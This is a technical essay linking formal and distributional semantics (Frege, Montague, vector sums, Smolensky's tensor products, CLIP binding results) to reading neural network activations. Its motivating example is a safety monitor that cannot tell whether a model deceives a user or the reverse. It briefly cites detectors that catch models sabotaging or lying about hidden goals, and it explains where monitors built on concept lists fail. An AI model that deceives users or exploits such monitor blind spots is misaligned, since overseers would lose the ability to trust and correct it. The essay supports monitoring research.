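# Lessons from formal and distributional semantics for interpreting neural network activations

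## The problem of composition in language and in network activations

The sentence "the model plans to deceive the user" contains the same words as "the user plans to deceive the model", but the two describe different situations. The first is a reason to shut an AI system down, while the second happens whenever somebody tries to trick a chatbot. *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair to argue that a safety monitor has to register who is deceiving whom as well as which concepts are present. Both sentences draw on the same unordered set of concepts, {model, user, plan, deceive}, so a monitor that registers only the concepts cannot tell them apart.

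Composition is the process by which words and grammar together produce the meaning of a sentence. Semantics, the study of meaning, has two approaches to it. Formal semantics treats sentences much like logical formulas, while distributional semantics represents words as lists of numbers computed from large collections of text. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, now faces the problem of composition too, because language models also turn sentences into lists of numbers, and researchers have to work out what those numbers encode.

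### Activations and the tools for reading them

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation for each token, which is a vector (an ordered list of numbers), often with thousands of entries. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer reads from a running vector for the token, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it.

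People who oversee a model have reason to examine its activations, because what the model writes can be false, and by the time it writes, it may already have acted. The activations exist before the output does, and they must contain whatever the model uses to choose its next word. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes detectors that work on activations and catch sabotage and deception that the model never put into words, including cases where a model lies about a hidden goal.

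Individual activation values are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for feature directions, which are directions in the space of activations that each stand for one concept. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case from 2024, in which a team found a component of a model's activations for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the team amplified it, the model's output kept returning to the bridge.

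Behind this search lies an assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give it, an activation h is a weighted sum of feature directions:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

Each v is a vector of length one that represents a concept, and each a is the strength with which that concept is present. Most of the weights are zero, since most concepts have nothing to do with the text at hand. If the directions are all perpendicular, a concept's weight can be recovered simply by taking the inner product of h with its direction (the sum of the products of matching entries), because every other concept contributes zero.

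A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, though, and a language model presumably needs far more concepts than that. Superposition is the proposed way out. The network stores more feature directions than it has dimensions by letting them overlap a little. The inner product then returns

⟨h, vᵢ⟩ = aᵢ + (the sum of aⱼ⟨vⱼ, vᵢ⟩ over all other features j)

and the term in brackets is interference. Suppose two directions have an inner product of 0.1, and the first concept is present with weight 3 while the second is absent. The readout for the second concept is then 0.3 when it should be zero. An error of that size is tolerable if few concepts are active at once, and how tolerable depends on the method of reading. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the smallest possible case, two features stored in a single dimension. Any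 linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each feature unexplained. A readout with one simple nonlinear step, which sets negative values to zero, recovers both almost perfectly as the features become rarer.

The hypothesis is an idealisation. Some features seem to need a plane or a larger subspace instead of one direction, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) generalises the formula to allow for them. But most everyday interpretability tools assume something close to the simple version.

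The simplest of these tools is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property from activations. For example, a researcher collects activations from honest and deceptive answers, labels them, and fits a linear function that separates the two groups. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains that such probes appeal to people who want to detect deception because they need few resources and no change to the model. But somebody must think of the property in advance, and a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues insist that showing use requires intervening on the feature and measuring what happens to behaviour.

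A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained without labels. Its encoder turns an activation h into a longer list of weights z, and its decoder uses those weights to add up directions from a learned dictionary D, so that h ≈ zD. Training penalises both the gap between h and its reconstruction and the total size of the weights in z. The second penalty pushes most weights to zero, and researchers hope that the few remaining ones correspond to concepts a person would recognise. If the linear representation hypothesis holds, training an SAE amounts to finding the v's and a's in the formula above from many h's.

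It is less certain whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find the network's own features. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) also cites growing evidence that SAEs often do worse than plain linear methods.

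Even if the tools worked perfectly, an SAE would return a list of active concepts with a strength for each. If its dictionary had one entry each for model, user, plan and deceive, the two lists for the opening pair would be the same.

### Compositionality in formal semantics

Formal semantics accounts for the structure that such a list leaves out. Its founding idea is the principle of compositionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states informally: the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine what the whole expression means. It is usually called Frege's principle, after the German logician Gottlob Frege, although *Frege in Space* (Baroni, Bernardi and Zamparelli, 2014) notes that Frege never explicitly stated it and that George Boole had arguably assumed it decades earlier.

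Frege supplied a way to make composition work. In his logical language, a name refers to an object, and a verb such as "conquered" refers to a function that takes two objects and returns true or false. This function returns true for Caesar and Gaul, in that order, and false for Cicero and Gaul. The order matters because the first argument is the conqueror and the second is the conquered.

The American logician Richard Montague turned the informal principle into mathematics. Montague (1970), in *Universal grammar*, describes a language as an algebra, meaning a set of expressions together with operations that build larger expressions out of smaller ones. Meanings form a second algebra, with one semantic operation to match each grammatical operation. The assignment of meanings to expressions must then be a homomorphism, a map that preserves structure. Write F for a grammatical operation, G for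 the semantic operation that corresponds to it, and m for the map from expressions to meanings. The requirement is

m(F(e₁, …, eₖ)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(eₖ))

In a compositional semantics, combining expressions and then taking the meaning of the whole must give the same result as taking the meanings of the parts and then combining them. Once every basic word has a meaning and every syntactic operation F has a corresponding semantic operation G, exactly one map from expressions to meanings satisfies this condition, so the meaning of every longer expression is fixed.

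Take the rule that joins a subject to a verb phrase:

"the model plans to deceive the user" = F("the model", "plans to deceive the user")

m("the model plans to deceive the user") = G(m("the model"), m("plans to deceive the user"))

Here m("the model") is a particular AI system, m("plans to deceive the user") is the set of those who plan to deceive the user, and G returns true if the system belongs to that set. For the reversed sentence, F and G stay the same but their inputs change, so G returns true if the user belongs to the set of those who plan to deceive the model. If the model plans to deceive the user but the user does not plan to deceive the model, the first sentence is true and the second is false.

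Montague's equation requires the meaning of the whole to depend only on the parts and their arrangement, but it does not require the arrangement to make a difference. If m assigns a vector to every word and every G is addition, the equation holds, so this is a compositional semantics in the full technical sense. Yet it gives both sentences of the pair the same vector. In a representation fit for a safety monitor, the arrangement must also make a difference.

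### Meaning from contexts

Montague's scheme explains how to combine the meanings of words but takes those meanings as given. Baroni and colleagues regard this gap as mainly a problem of size. A person finishing high school may know as many as 60,000 content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, which is too many for anyone to describe by hand how each behaves in every context. A logical formula also doesn't show that cats are more like dogs than like snakes.

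Distributional semantics starts from the words. Its central claim, the distributional hypothesis, is that words which occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. The linguist Zellig Harris proposed it in the 1950s, and J. R. Firth gave it its slogan, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." In practice one counts. Grefenstette (2013), in *Category-Theoretic Quantitative Compositional Distributional Models of Natural Language Semantics*, works through a toy example with three context words, "furry", "pet" and "stroke", and records how often each appears in the same sentence as the word of interest:

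| | furry | pet | stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| cat | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| snake | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each row is a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine is about 0.84 for dog and cat and about 0.71 for dog and snake. Real systems use thousands of contexts and adjust the raw counts, but the principle is the same.

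Counting contexts does not work for sentences, because most sentences occur only once in any collection of text. *Linguistic Matrix Theory* (2017) reports the same shortage of data for phrases. A sentence that nobody has written before has a count of zero in every context, and a vector of zeros has no direction and so no similarity to anything. Yet people understand new sentences all the time, presumably by combining what they know about the words. Distributional semantics therefore needs a composition operation. Formal semantics has many, but none designed for vectors. Boleda and Herbelot, in *Formal Distributional Semantics*, fairly describe the strengths of the two approaches as complementary, but this leaves open how to combine them.

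### Binding, and four attempts to do it with vectors

Cognitive scientists study a version of this difficulty called the binding problem, which is how a brain keeps track of which features belong to which objects. In a sentence, binding means recording which filler, such as the model or the user, has which role, such as deceiver or deceived. A vector that doesn't record these pairings is a bag of concepts.

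The linear representation hypothesis permits treating each pairing of a word with a role as its own concept, with one direction for "model as deceiver" and another for "model as deceived". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, object that the number of such concepts would be hopelessly large. This may not be true for simple sentences, since 50,000 words and ten roles make 500,000 directions, which superposition might conceivably accommodate. But roles nest, as in "the auditor reported that the model plans to deceive the user", and the number of directions multiplies with each level. Zhang and McCoy's other objection seems more serious. Separate directions fail to capture how the concepts are related, so nothing would show that the two "model" directions are about the same model.

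Trained networks evidently have some way of handling binding. Dawlah and colleagues could read an entity's role with near-perfect accuracy from the full residual stream of three language models, but not from the small part that one proposed monitor would use. It is harder to determine how the networks handle binding, but several older lines of research offer possible answers.

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were intrinsically limited in representing structured relations. Paul Smolensky published one of the best-known replies in 1990. His tensor product representations give every filler and every role its own vector and bind each filler to its role by multiplying their vectors.

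Smolensky's bound pairs are larger than the vectors they combine. During the 1990s Tony Plate, Ross Gayler and Pentti Kanerva developed alternatives, now known as vector-symbolic architectures, in which binding produces a vector of the same size as its inputs, but recovering those inputs introduces noise.

Computational linguists came to the problem later, when they already had word vectors from corpora and wanted vectors for phrases too. In 2008, Jeff Mitchell and Mirella Lapata compared simple arithmetic operations for combining two word vectors, testing them against human judgements of similarity. Their work helped establish compositional distributional semantics as a field.

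In 2010 Bob Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Stephen Clark brought grammar back into distributional semantics with a framework usually called DisCoCat. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with structure-preserving maps, so that a sentence's grammar determines how its word meanings combine. *Multi-Step Regression Learning for Compositional Distributional Semantics* (Grefenstette, Dinu and colleagues, 2013) describes its model, which follows this approach, as an emulation of formal semantics, with arguments as vectors and functions as tensors (arrays of numbers that act on vectors).

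All of these researchers could choose an operation and then test how well it performed, but someone studying a trained network starts with the activation and must infer the operation, if there is a single one. Wattenberg and Viégas think the older proposals are worth having even if no network follows any of them exactly, because a mechanism that people can understand may still be a useful approximation. They also warn that searching for features without considering composition may turn up several directions for what is really one concept, or miss relational information altogether.

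## Adding vectors and the limits of a bag of concepts

The simplest way to combine two word vectors, a and b, is to add them: p = a + b. Researchers in distributional semantics long did this by default, often dividing by the number of words to get an average, which points in the same direction. Under the linear representation hypothesis, concepts combine in much the same way. If a network built its activations only by adding up the concepts in a sentence, the activations would lose the same kinds of information that are lost when word vectors are added.

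### Sums, products and weights

Suppose the content words of the two sentences about deception have these made-up vectors: model = (3, 1), user = (1, 2), plan = (1, 1) and deceive = (2, 4). Adding them in the order of each sentence gives

model + plan + deceive + user = (3 + 1 + 2 + 1, 1 + 1 + 4 + 2) = (7, 8)

user + plan + deceive + model = (1 + 1 + 2 + 3, 2 + 1 + 4 + 1) = (7, 8)

Other numbers would not help, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

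The elementwise product multiplies matching entries instead, so that pᵢ = aᵢbᵢ. It gives (3 × 1 × 2 × 1, 1 × 1 × 4 × 2) = (6, 8) for both sentences. Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, nevertheless found it more appealing than the sum, because it emphasizes the parts of each word's meaning that are relevant to the other. In their toy example, "horse" has counts of 6 and 10 for the contexts "stable" and "gallop", and "run" has 8 and 4. The products are 48 and 40, while no other context gets more than 8. However, a zero in any of the vectors makes the matching entry of the product zero. "Horse" occurs with "jockey" four times but "run" never does, so the combined vector has a zero for "jockey".

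A weighted sum, p = αa + βb, separates the two sentences. If the deceiver gets weight 2 and the deceived weight 1, the nouns contribute 2(3, 1) + (1, 2) = (7, 4) to the first sentence and 2(1, 2) + (3, 1) = (5, 5) to the second. But in an activation, the weight already represents how strongly a concept is present. Someone who finds "model" at strength 2 and "user" at strength 1 cannot tell whether the model is the deceiver or the text is more about the model.

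### One matrix for each position

A better repair replaces the weights with matrices. To represent the ordered pair (x, y), fix two different matrices A and B and compute

r = Ax + By

Mitchell and Lapata wrote down this general form in 2008, but the weighted sums they tested only scaled each vector by a number. Wattenberg and Viégas consider the general form as a possible description of what trained networks do.

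Let x be the deceiver and y the deceived, and let model = (1, 0, 0, 0) and user = (0, 1, 0, 0). A leaves a vector unchanged, while B swaps its first two entries with its last two. Leaving out the verbs, which contribute the same to both sentences, the results are

"the model plans to deceive the user": r = (1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 1) = (1, 0, 0, 1)

"the user plans to deceive the model": r = (0, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

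The inner product of r with A·model, which is (1, 0, 0, 0), tests whether the model is the deceiver. It is 1 for the first sentence and 0 for the second. The inner product of r with B·model, which is (0, 0, 1, 0), tests whether the model is the one deceived. It is 0 for the first sentence and 1 for the second.

The readout is exact here because each of the four combinations of word and position has its own direction, perpendicular to the other three. In a large space, A and B can be random orthogonal matrices (which preserve lengths and angles). If the feature directions vᵢ are nearly perpendicular, then the directions Avᵢ and Bvᵢ will be nearly perpendicular too. But directions that are only nearly perpendicular interfere with each other, and each position adds another full set of them to the space, so the readout from a long list becomes noisy.

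This scheme also gives "model as deceiver" and "model as deceived" separate directions. Zhang and McCoy object that, with separate directions, nothing shows that the two are about the same model. In this scheme the matrices connect them, because A and B are the same for every word. Applying the inverse of A and then B turns any "as deceiver" direction into the matching "as deceived" direction. But someone reading the vector has to know the matrices to see the connection, and a sparse autoencoder trained on such vectors would probably list Av and Bv as two unrelated features.

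Because r is no larger than x or y, it can take the place of either one in another sum. "The auditor reported that the model plans to deceive the user" becomes A·auditor + B(A·model + B·user), where the vector for "user" is multiplied by B twice. This nesting requires matrices for which AB and BA differ. Random matrices almost always meet this condition, but the pair above does not.

The formula closely resembles the output of attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. An attention layer consists of several heads. Each head reads vectors from other tokens, multiplies them by a fixed matrix of its own and adds the result to the current token's residual stream:

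x + A₁y₁ + A₂y₂ + … + Aₖyₖ

If one head fetched the subject of "deceive" and another its object, the residual stream at the verb would hold both, each transformed by its head's matrix. Wattenberg and Viégas call the analogy suggestive but not exact. Transformers also apply nonlinear steps, and each head's matrix has low rank, so it passes on only some directions. Nothing guarantees that the matrices of different heads keep their outputs separate. So a transformer has the parts needed for matrix binding, but a trained one may not use them this way.

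### How simple arithmetic did on language tasks

In a 2008 experiment, Mitchell and Lapata used sentences in which the subject determines the sense of the verb. For example, "glowed" means roughly "burned" when said of a fire and "beamed" when said of a face. Forty-nine volunteers rated the similarity of 120 sentence pairs, such as "the fire glowed" with "the fire burned" and "the fire glowed" with "the fire beamed". Mitchell and Lapata built the word vectors from the British National Corpus, with one entry for each of 2,000 context words. They scored each operation by the rank correlation between its cosines and the human ratings, which is 1 if the two put the items in the same order and 0 if they are unrelated.

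The sum scored 0.04, the weighted sum 0.09 and the product 0.17. The verb's vector alone scored 0.08, so adding the subject did not help. Agreement between the volunteers was 0.40, which serves as a ceiling. The sum gave the right and wrong senses the same average cosine, 0.59, presumably because both sentences in a comparison contain the same noun.

Mitchell and Lapata (2010), in *Composition in Distributional Models of Semantics*, moved on to two-word phrases, with 108 pairs for each of three constructions. The pairs ranged from "vast amount" and "large quantity" to "practical difficulty" and "cold air". They obtained these correlations:

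| | Adjective–noun | Noun–noun | Verb–object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Weighted sum | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Elementwise product | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Tensor product | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Circular convolution | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Main word alone | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Agreement between people | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Researchers had proposed two of the operations in the table, the tensor product and circular convolution, for binding. The tensor product multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and circular convolution compresses those products back to the original size. Neither beat the plain product, which reached the human ceiling on noun–noun phrases. Convolution did worst of all, though the comparison is a little unfair because convolution works best on random vectors and word counts are far from random.

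Which simple operation worked best depended on the word vectors. When Mitchell and Lapata switched to vectors of topic probabilities, most of which are close to zero, the product's score on adjective–noun phrases fell to 0.25, below the sum's 0.37.

Blacoe and Lapata (2012), in *A Comparison of Vector-based Representations for Semantic Composition*, then tested the sum and the product against a recursive autoencoder, a neural network that combines vectors step by step along a sentence's grammatical tree. They tried each method with three kinds of word vector. On the phrase pairs, the product with simple co-occurrence counts gave the best result for every construction (0.48, 0.50 and 0.35). They also tested paraphrase detection, which means deciding whether two sentences mean the same, on the 5,801 sentence pairs of the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus. Always answering yes is right 66.5%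 of the time. The best sum reached 73.5%, the best product 73.0% and the best autoencoder 70.3%. They concluded that "simple is best", although an earlier system built on the same kind of autoencoder, with an extra step for comparing the two sentences part by part, had reached 76.8%.

Adding vectors is crude, but it was hard to beat, partly because a sum preserves what a text is about, which for many purposes is most of what matters. Mitchell and Lapata note that earlier successes of addition, in document indexing and essay grading, depended on the gist of a document more than on the meaning of its sentences.

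The other part came from the tests. In the phrase experiments, both members of a pair always had the same construction, either adjective before noun or verb before object, and no phrase was paired with its own reversal, so an operation that ignores word order lost almost nothing. On tasks like these, even the categorical model, which follows grammar closely, had early scores only comparable to the product's.

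The paraphrase corpus contains whole sentences, but Blacoe and Lapata's two best models gave the classifier only four numbers: the cosine between the sentence vectors, the length of each sentence and the number of words they share. For the two sentences about deception, the cosine is 1, the lengths are equal and every word is shared. A sentence compared with itself gives the same values, so the classifier would have to treat the two sentences as identical. It could score 73% only because the corpus contained few such pairs. The results therefore show that people's similarity judgements about short phrases, and the paraphrase labels in one corpus, depend little on word order, but they are not evidence that a sum represents who did what to whom.

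### The same pattern in image and text models

A decade later, researchers found the same difficulty in models that match pictures to captions. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. One encoder turns an image into a vector, and another turns a caption into a vector of the same size. Training raises the cosine between the vectors of matching images and captions and lowers it for other pairs. In *Does CLIP bind concepts?* (2024), Martha Lewis and colleagues studied CLIP with composition models from distributional semantics, using controlled scenes in which two objects have different attributes.

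*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARO (Attribution, Relation, and Order), a benchmark with more than 50,000 cases. In two of its four parts, the model chooses between a true caption and one with the attributes or the relation changed, as *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023) describes. In the other two, it chooses among five word orders. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports that CLIP scores 63% on both of the two-caption parts, where guessing gives 50%.

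Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that the training task is the cause. A model can usually pick the right caption for a photograph out of thousands by knowing only which things are in it, because few of the other captions mention the same things in a different arrangement. The phrase and paraphrase tests have the same weakness, but here it affects what a model learns as well as how people score it. They added rearranged captions to the training data as wrong answers, and the retrained model scored 81% on relations and 71% on attributes.

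Such gains may be overstated. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that "blind" models, which never saw the image, outperformed the best vision-language models on the existing benchmarks. Rules that create wrong captions by swapping or replacing words tend to produce odd sentences, so a model can often pick the true caption by choosing the more natural one. Hsieh and colleagues instead had language models write fluent, sensible wrong captions, filtered them to remove remaining biases, and concluded that earlier work had hugely overestimated its improvements.

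CLIP's scores on SugarCrepe fit the bag-of-concepts account fairly well. Koishigarina and colleagues report that CLIP picks the right caption 80% of the time when the wrong one replaces a concept and 73% when it adds one, but only 62% when it just swaps concepts already in the right caption.

It would be natural to conclude that CLIP's vectors contain no binding information. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, offer a proof to this effect for an idealised CLIP. They argue that, for simple matching to work, the vector for a scene with two objects must be the sum of the objects' vectors, rescaled to length one, and that an attribute must shift an object's vector in the attribute's own direction. Apart from the scaling, it follows that

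(cube + red) + (sphere + blue) = (cube + blue) + (sphere + red)

so a red cube with a blue sphere gets the same vector as a blue cube with a red sphere. On CLEVR-bind, a test with rendered coloured shapes, they found CLIP and several similar models at 11% to 22%, below the 25% that guessing would give.

Koishigarina and colleagues tested each encoder separately and got a different answer. CLIP performed close to chance on three sets of artificial scenes when matching images with captions whose attributes might be swapped. But they also trained linear probes on the image vectors alone and on the caption vectors alone, using one probe per object to predict its attribute, such as the colour of a cube. On combinations that never occurred in the training set, accuracy was between 95% and 100% in every case. Both vectors contained the information about which attribute belonged to which object,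 but the two encoders stored it differently, so the cosine between the vectors didn't capture it. Applying a single matrix to the caption vectors, with CLIP itself unchanged, raised accuracy on swapped captions from 58% to 95% on one of the datasets.

That result is hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' claim that re-projecting the vectors cannot help. Their proof assumes that CLIP's vectors are exact sums of object and attribute vectors, which is probably false of the real model. The proof still shows what follows if a network only adds vectors.

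The probe scores need a stricter baseline than chance, though. Koishigarina and colleagues compare them with random guessing among eight colours, which is right 12% of the time. But a perfect bag of concepts would reveal that the scene contains red and blue, and a guess between the two would be right half the time. The team also trained encoders to report only which attributes were present, not which objects had them, and probes on these still reached 66% for images and 85% for text. Training a network to act as a bag of concepts evidently doesn't remove all binding information from its vectors. CLIP's own scores are clearly higher, so the finding stands, but a probe accuracy of 80% in a two-object scene would be weak evidence that a model had learned to bind.

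All these figures come from CLIP and models of its generation, so they don't settle how well the multimodal systems of late 2026 bind. Many newer systems process image and text together instead of comparing two finished vectors, which removes CLIP's bottleneck but doesn't guarantee correct binding. In a 2024 study, LLaVA-1.5, a chatbot that receives images through a CLIP encoder, did poorly at tasks such as finding one red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. Koishigarina and colleagues' classifiers could do a similar search from CLIP's image vectors with more than 80% accuracy. Researchers are still studying how models that compress each input into one vector can bind concepts, as in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026).

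### Testing readouts on minimal pairs

Anyone who builds a readout for activations can easily repeat the mistake of the early test sets. Suppose a deception monitor is tested on 1,000 sentences, and the words alone give the answer in 950 of them. A monitor that detects only which concepts are present can get all 950 right and guess half of the remaining 50 correctly. Its accuracy would be 97.5%, even though it does no better than chance when the answer depends on who is deceiving whom.

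The remedy is to score the readout separately on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that contain the same concepts and differ only in how those concepts are related, such as the two about the model and the user. A pure bag of concepts gives the same answer for both sentences. If the correct answers differ, it gets one right and one wrong, so its accuracy is exactly 50% however good its list of concepts is.

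A classifier can beat 50% without representing roles if the model is the deceiver in most of the training sentences, or if one order sounds odd. As in SugarCrepe, both orders should therefore be about equally plausible, and a text-only baseline should fail. The result can also depend on the readout. CLIP's vectors passed with a purpose-built probe but failed with the cosine that CLIP-based systems use. Dawlah and colleagues found the same difference between the full residual stream and the part of it that a proposed monitor would read.

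A list of concepts is enough for many tasks. A filter that flags every discussion of nerve-agent synthesis can use one, because it should fire regardless of who is doing the synthesis. In a scene with a single object, "red" and "sphere" can only describe that object, so there is nothing to bind. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, averaged CLIP's vectors for images of single coloured shapes to get a direction for each colour, each shape and each combination. A weighted sum of the scores for "red" and "sphere" then predicted the score for "red sphere" with an average precision of at least 0.97 out of 1. On photographs of birds, which they labelled by colour and size, the figure was 0.81, so addition can be imprecise even where binding is not an issue.

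Often the words alone are enough to tell who did what to whom. Given the set {hacker, steal, password}, a reader can infer that the hacker stole the password, because a password cannot steal. A bag of concepts fails when either participant could plausibly fill either role, as with verbs such as deceive, threaten, obey, report and shut down when the participants are people and AI systems.

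## Tensor products that bind fillers to roles

Sentences with verbs such as "deceive" and "obey" need a representation that records who fills which role. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, introduces the tensor product representation (TPR), which takes the tensor product of each filler vector with its role vector and adds up the results. For a fixed role, taking the product is equivalent to multiplying the filler by a fixed matrix, so the method is closely related to Ax + By. However, the output is larger than the input, which makes exact recovery of the fillers possible.

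### Building a tensor and taking it apart

Somebody first has to decide which roles a structure has. They might be positions in a string, places in a tree or parts in an event. For the two sentences about deception, again without their verbs, two roles are enough: the agent, who does the deceiving, and the patient, who is on the receiving end. Let

model = (1, 0), user = (0, 1)

agent = (1, 0), patient = (0.6, 0.8)

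The role vectors both have length one, but they overlap, with an inner product of 0.6.

The outer product f ⊗ r binds a filler f to a role r. It is a table with one row for each entry of f and one column for each entry of r, and each cell contains the product of the two entries. For "the model plans to deceive the user",

model ⊗ agent has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0)

user ⊗ patient has the rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8)

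and their sum, T, has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The reversed sentence gives the same two rows in the opposite order, so the two sentences now have different representations.

Unbinding recovers the filler of a given role. Multiplying T by a vector u, which means taking the inner product of each row with u, gives

Tu = (agent · u) model + (patient · u) user

To leave only the agent's filler, u must have an inner product of 1 with the agent vector and 0 with the patient vector. The vector (1, −0.75) meets both conditions, since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. The unbinding vector for the patient is (0, 1.25). Then

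T(1, −0.75) = (1, 0.6 − 0.6) = (1, 0) = model

T(0, 1.25) = (0, 0.8 × 1.25) = (0, 1) = user

Both fillers come back exactly.

Finding an unbinding vector requires knowing all the other roles in use. Multiplying by the role vector itself, which Smolensky calls self-addressing unbinding, avoids this requirement but also returns other fillers if their roles aren't orthogonal to it. For example, T(1, 0) = (1, 0.6), which is the model plus 0.6 of the user. In general, the weight of each wrong filler relative to the right one is the cosine of the angle between their roles times the ratio of the wrong role's length to the right role's.

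| Multiply by | "the model plans to deceive the user" | "the user plans to deceive the model" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.75), unbinds the agent | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1.25), unbinds the patient | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0), the agent vector itself | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), the patient vector itself | (0.6, 1) | (1, 0.6) |

The shortcut still points to the right filler here, but only because both fillers are equally strong. If the user were present at strength 2, multiplying by the agent vector would give (1, 1.2), and the user would look like the deceiver. Exact unbinding would still return (1, 0).

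We can also use the same table to find a given participant's role. Taking the inner product of each column of T with the model's vector gives (1, 0), the agent role. For the reversed sentence, it gives (0.6, 0.8), the patient role. If the model deceives itself, the result is the sum of the two role vectors.

Multiplication also determines how similar the bound pairs are. The inner product of f ⊗ r and f′ ⊗ r′ is the inner product of the fillers times the inner product of the roles. "Model as agent" and "model as patient" therefore have a similarity of 0.6, while "model as agent" and "user as agent" have a similarity of zero even though they share a role. Martin and Doumas (2019), in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems*, argue that a brain that bound things by multiplication could not achieve the compositionality of human thought. Their claim is about brains, and an artificial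 network might well use a method that brains do not.

### When recovery is exact

Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact whenever the role vectors in the structure are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The role vectors need not be perpendicular. The proof also assumes that each role has only one filler.

Vectors with two entries allow at most two independent roles. Suppose we add a third role, instrument = (0, 1), for sentences such as "the model deceives the user with a forged log". Then patient = 0.6 agent + 0.8 instrument, so no readout can distinguish the user as patient from the user as agent at strength 0.6 plus the user as instrument at strength 0.8, because both have the same table. Ten independent roles require role vectors with at least ten entries, so if the fillers have 1,000 entries, the table has at least 10,000.

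When role vectors have fewer entries than there are roles, recovery gets worse gradually. Smolensky considers role vectors of length one pointing in random directions in N dimensions. The average size of the overlap between two of them is about √(2/(π(N − 1))), or 0.025 for N = 1,000. With the self-addressing shortcut, the expected weights of the wrong fillers add up to the weight of the right one at about 40 bindings. Smolensky calls this kind of estimate very conservative because the errors have both signs and partly cancel.

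The assumption of one filler per role causes trouble when a text describes more than one event. Suppose a text reports that the model deceived the user and that the auditor deceived the developer. Adding the tensors for both events gives two agents and two patients, and the sum would be the same if the model had deceived the developer and the auditor had deceived the user. The binding problem therefore recurs at the level of events, because we can't tell from the sum which agent goes with which patient.

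Smolensky describes the same confusion for pairs of letters, where "ab" with "cd" looks the same as "ad" with "cb", and resolves it by letting roles include the neighbouring element. The model would then fill the role "deceiver of the user", which is itself a product of two vectors, so the whole binding is a product of three.

### Trees and what they cost

The same idea extends to phrases inside phrases. In a simple tree for "model deceive user", "model" is the left branch, and the right branch splits again into "deceive" and "user". Each place in the tree gets its own role:

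model ⊗ left + deceive ⊗ (left of right) + user ⊗ (right of right)

If these roles are independent, a single fixed matrix can extract the whole right branch. It deletes whatever is on the left, then changes "left of right" to "left" and "right of right" to "right". The result is deceive ⊗ left + user ⊗ right, which is the representation of "deceive user" on its own. Another fixed linear operation joins two trees into a larger one. Smolensky proved that these operations reproduce the basic tree operations of the programming language LISP. They work for any words and move the whole branch in one step.

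The role vector for a deeper place can also be built as a product, with "left of right" = left ⊗ right. With n entries per filler and m per role, a word at depth d then takes up n × mᵈ entries. For n = 1,000 and m = 2, that is 2,000 entries at depth 1, 32,000 at depth 5 and just over a million at depth 10. Words at different depths have tables of different sizes, so they also need separate storage.

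Choosing better role vectors would not avoid this growth. A tree with two branches at every node has 2ᵈ places at depth d, and recovering the fillers from all of them exactly requires at least that many independent role vectors. Smolensky lists the "potentially prohibitive growth" among the method's open problems. But real sentences fill only a few of the possible places, so other schemes can keep the vector at a fixed size by accepting some noise.

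A transformer's residual stream has a fixed size, so it cannot contain the full table for deep trees. When McCoy and colleagues fit tensor products to trained networks, they add a matrix that maps the table to a vector of the network's size. If that matrix compresses the table too much, exact unbinding is no longer possible.

### The dispute over systematicity

Smolensky was answering an argument that Fodor and Pylyshyn made in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). It starts from systematicity, the observation that people who can understand some sentences can also understand certain others. For example, anyone who can think that Jack loves Jill can also think that Jill loves Jack. A symbolic system explains this easily, because the rule that combines "Jack", "loves" and "Jill" also lets the two names swap places. Some critics denied that thought is systematic, and according to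 *Systematicity redux* (2009), which defends the idea, others claimed not to understand it.

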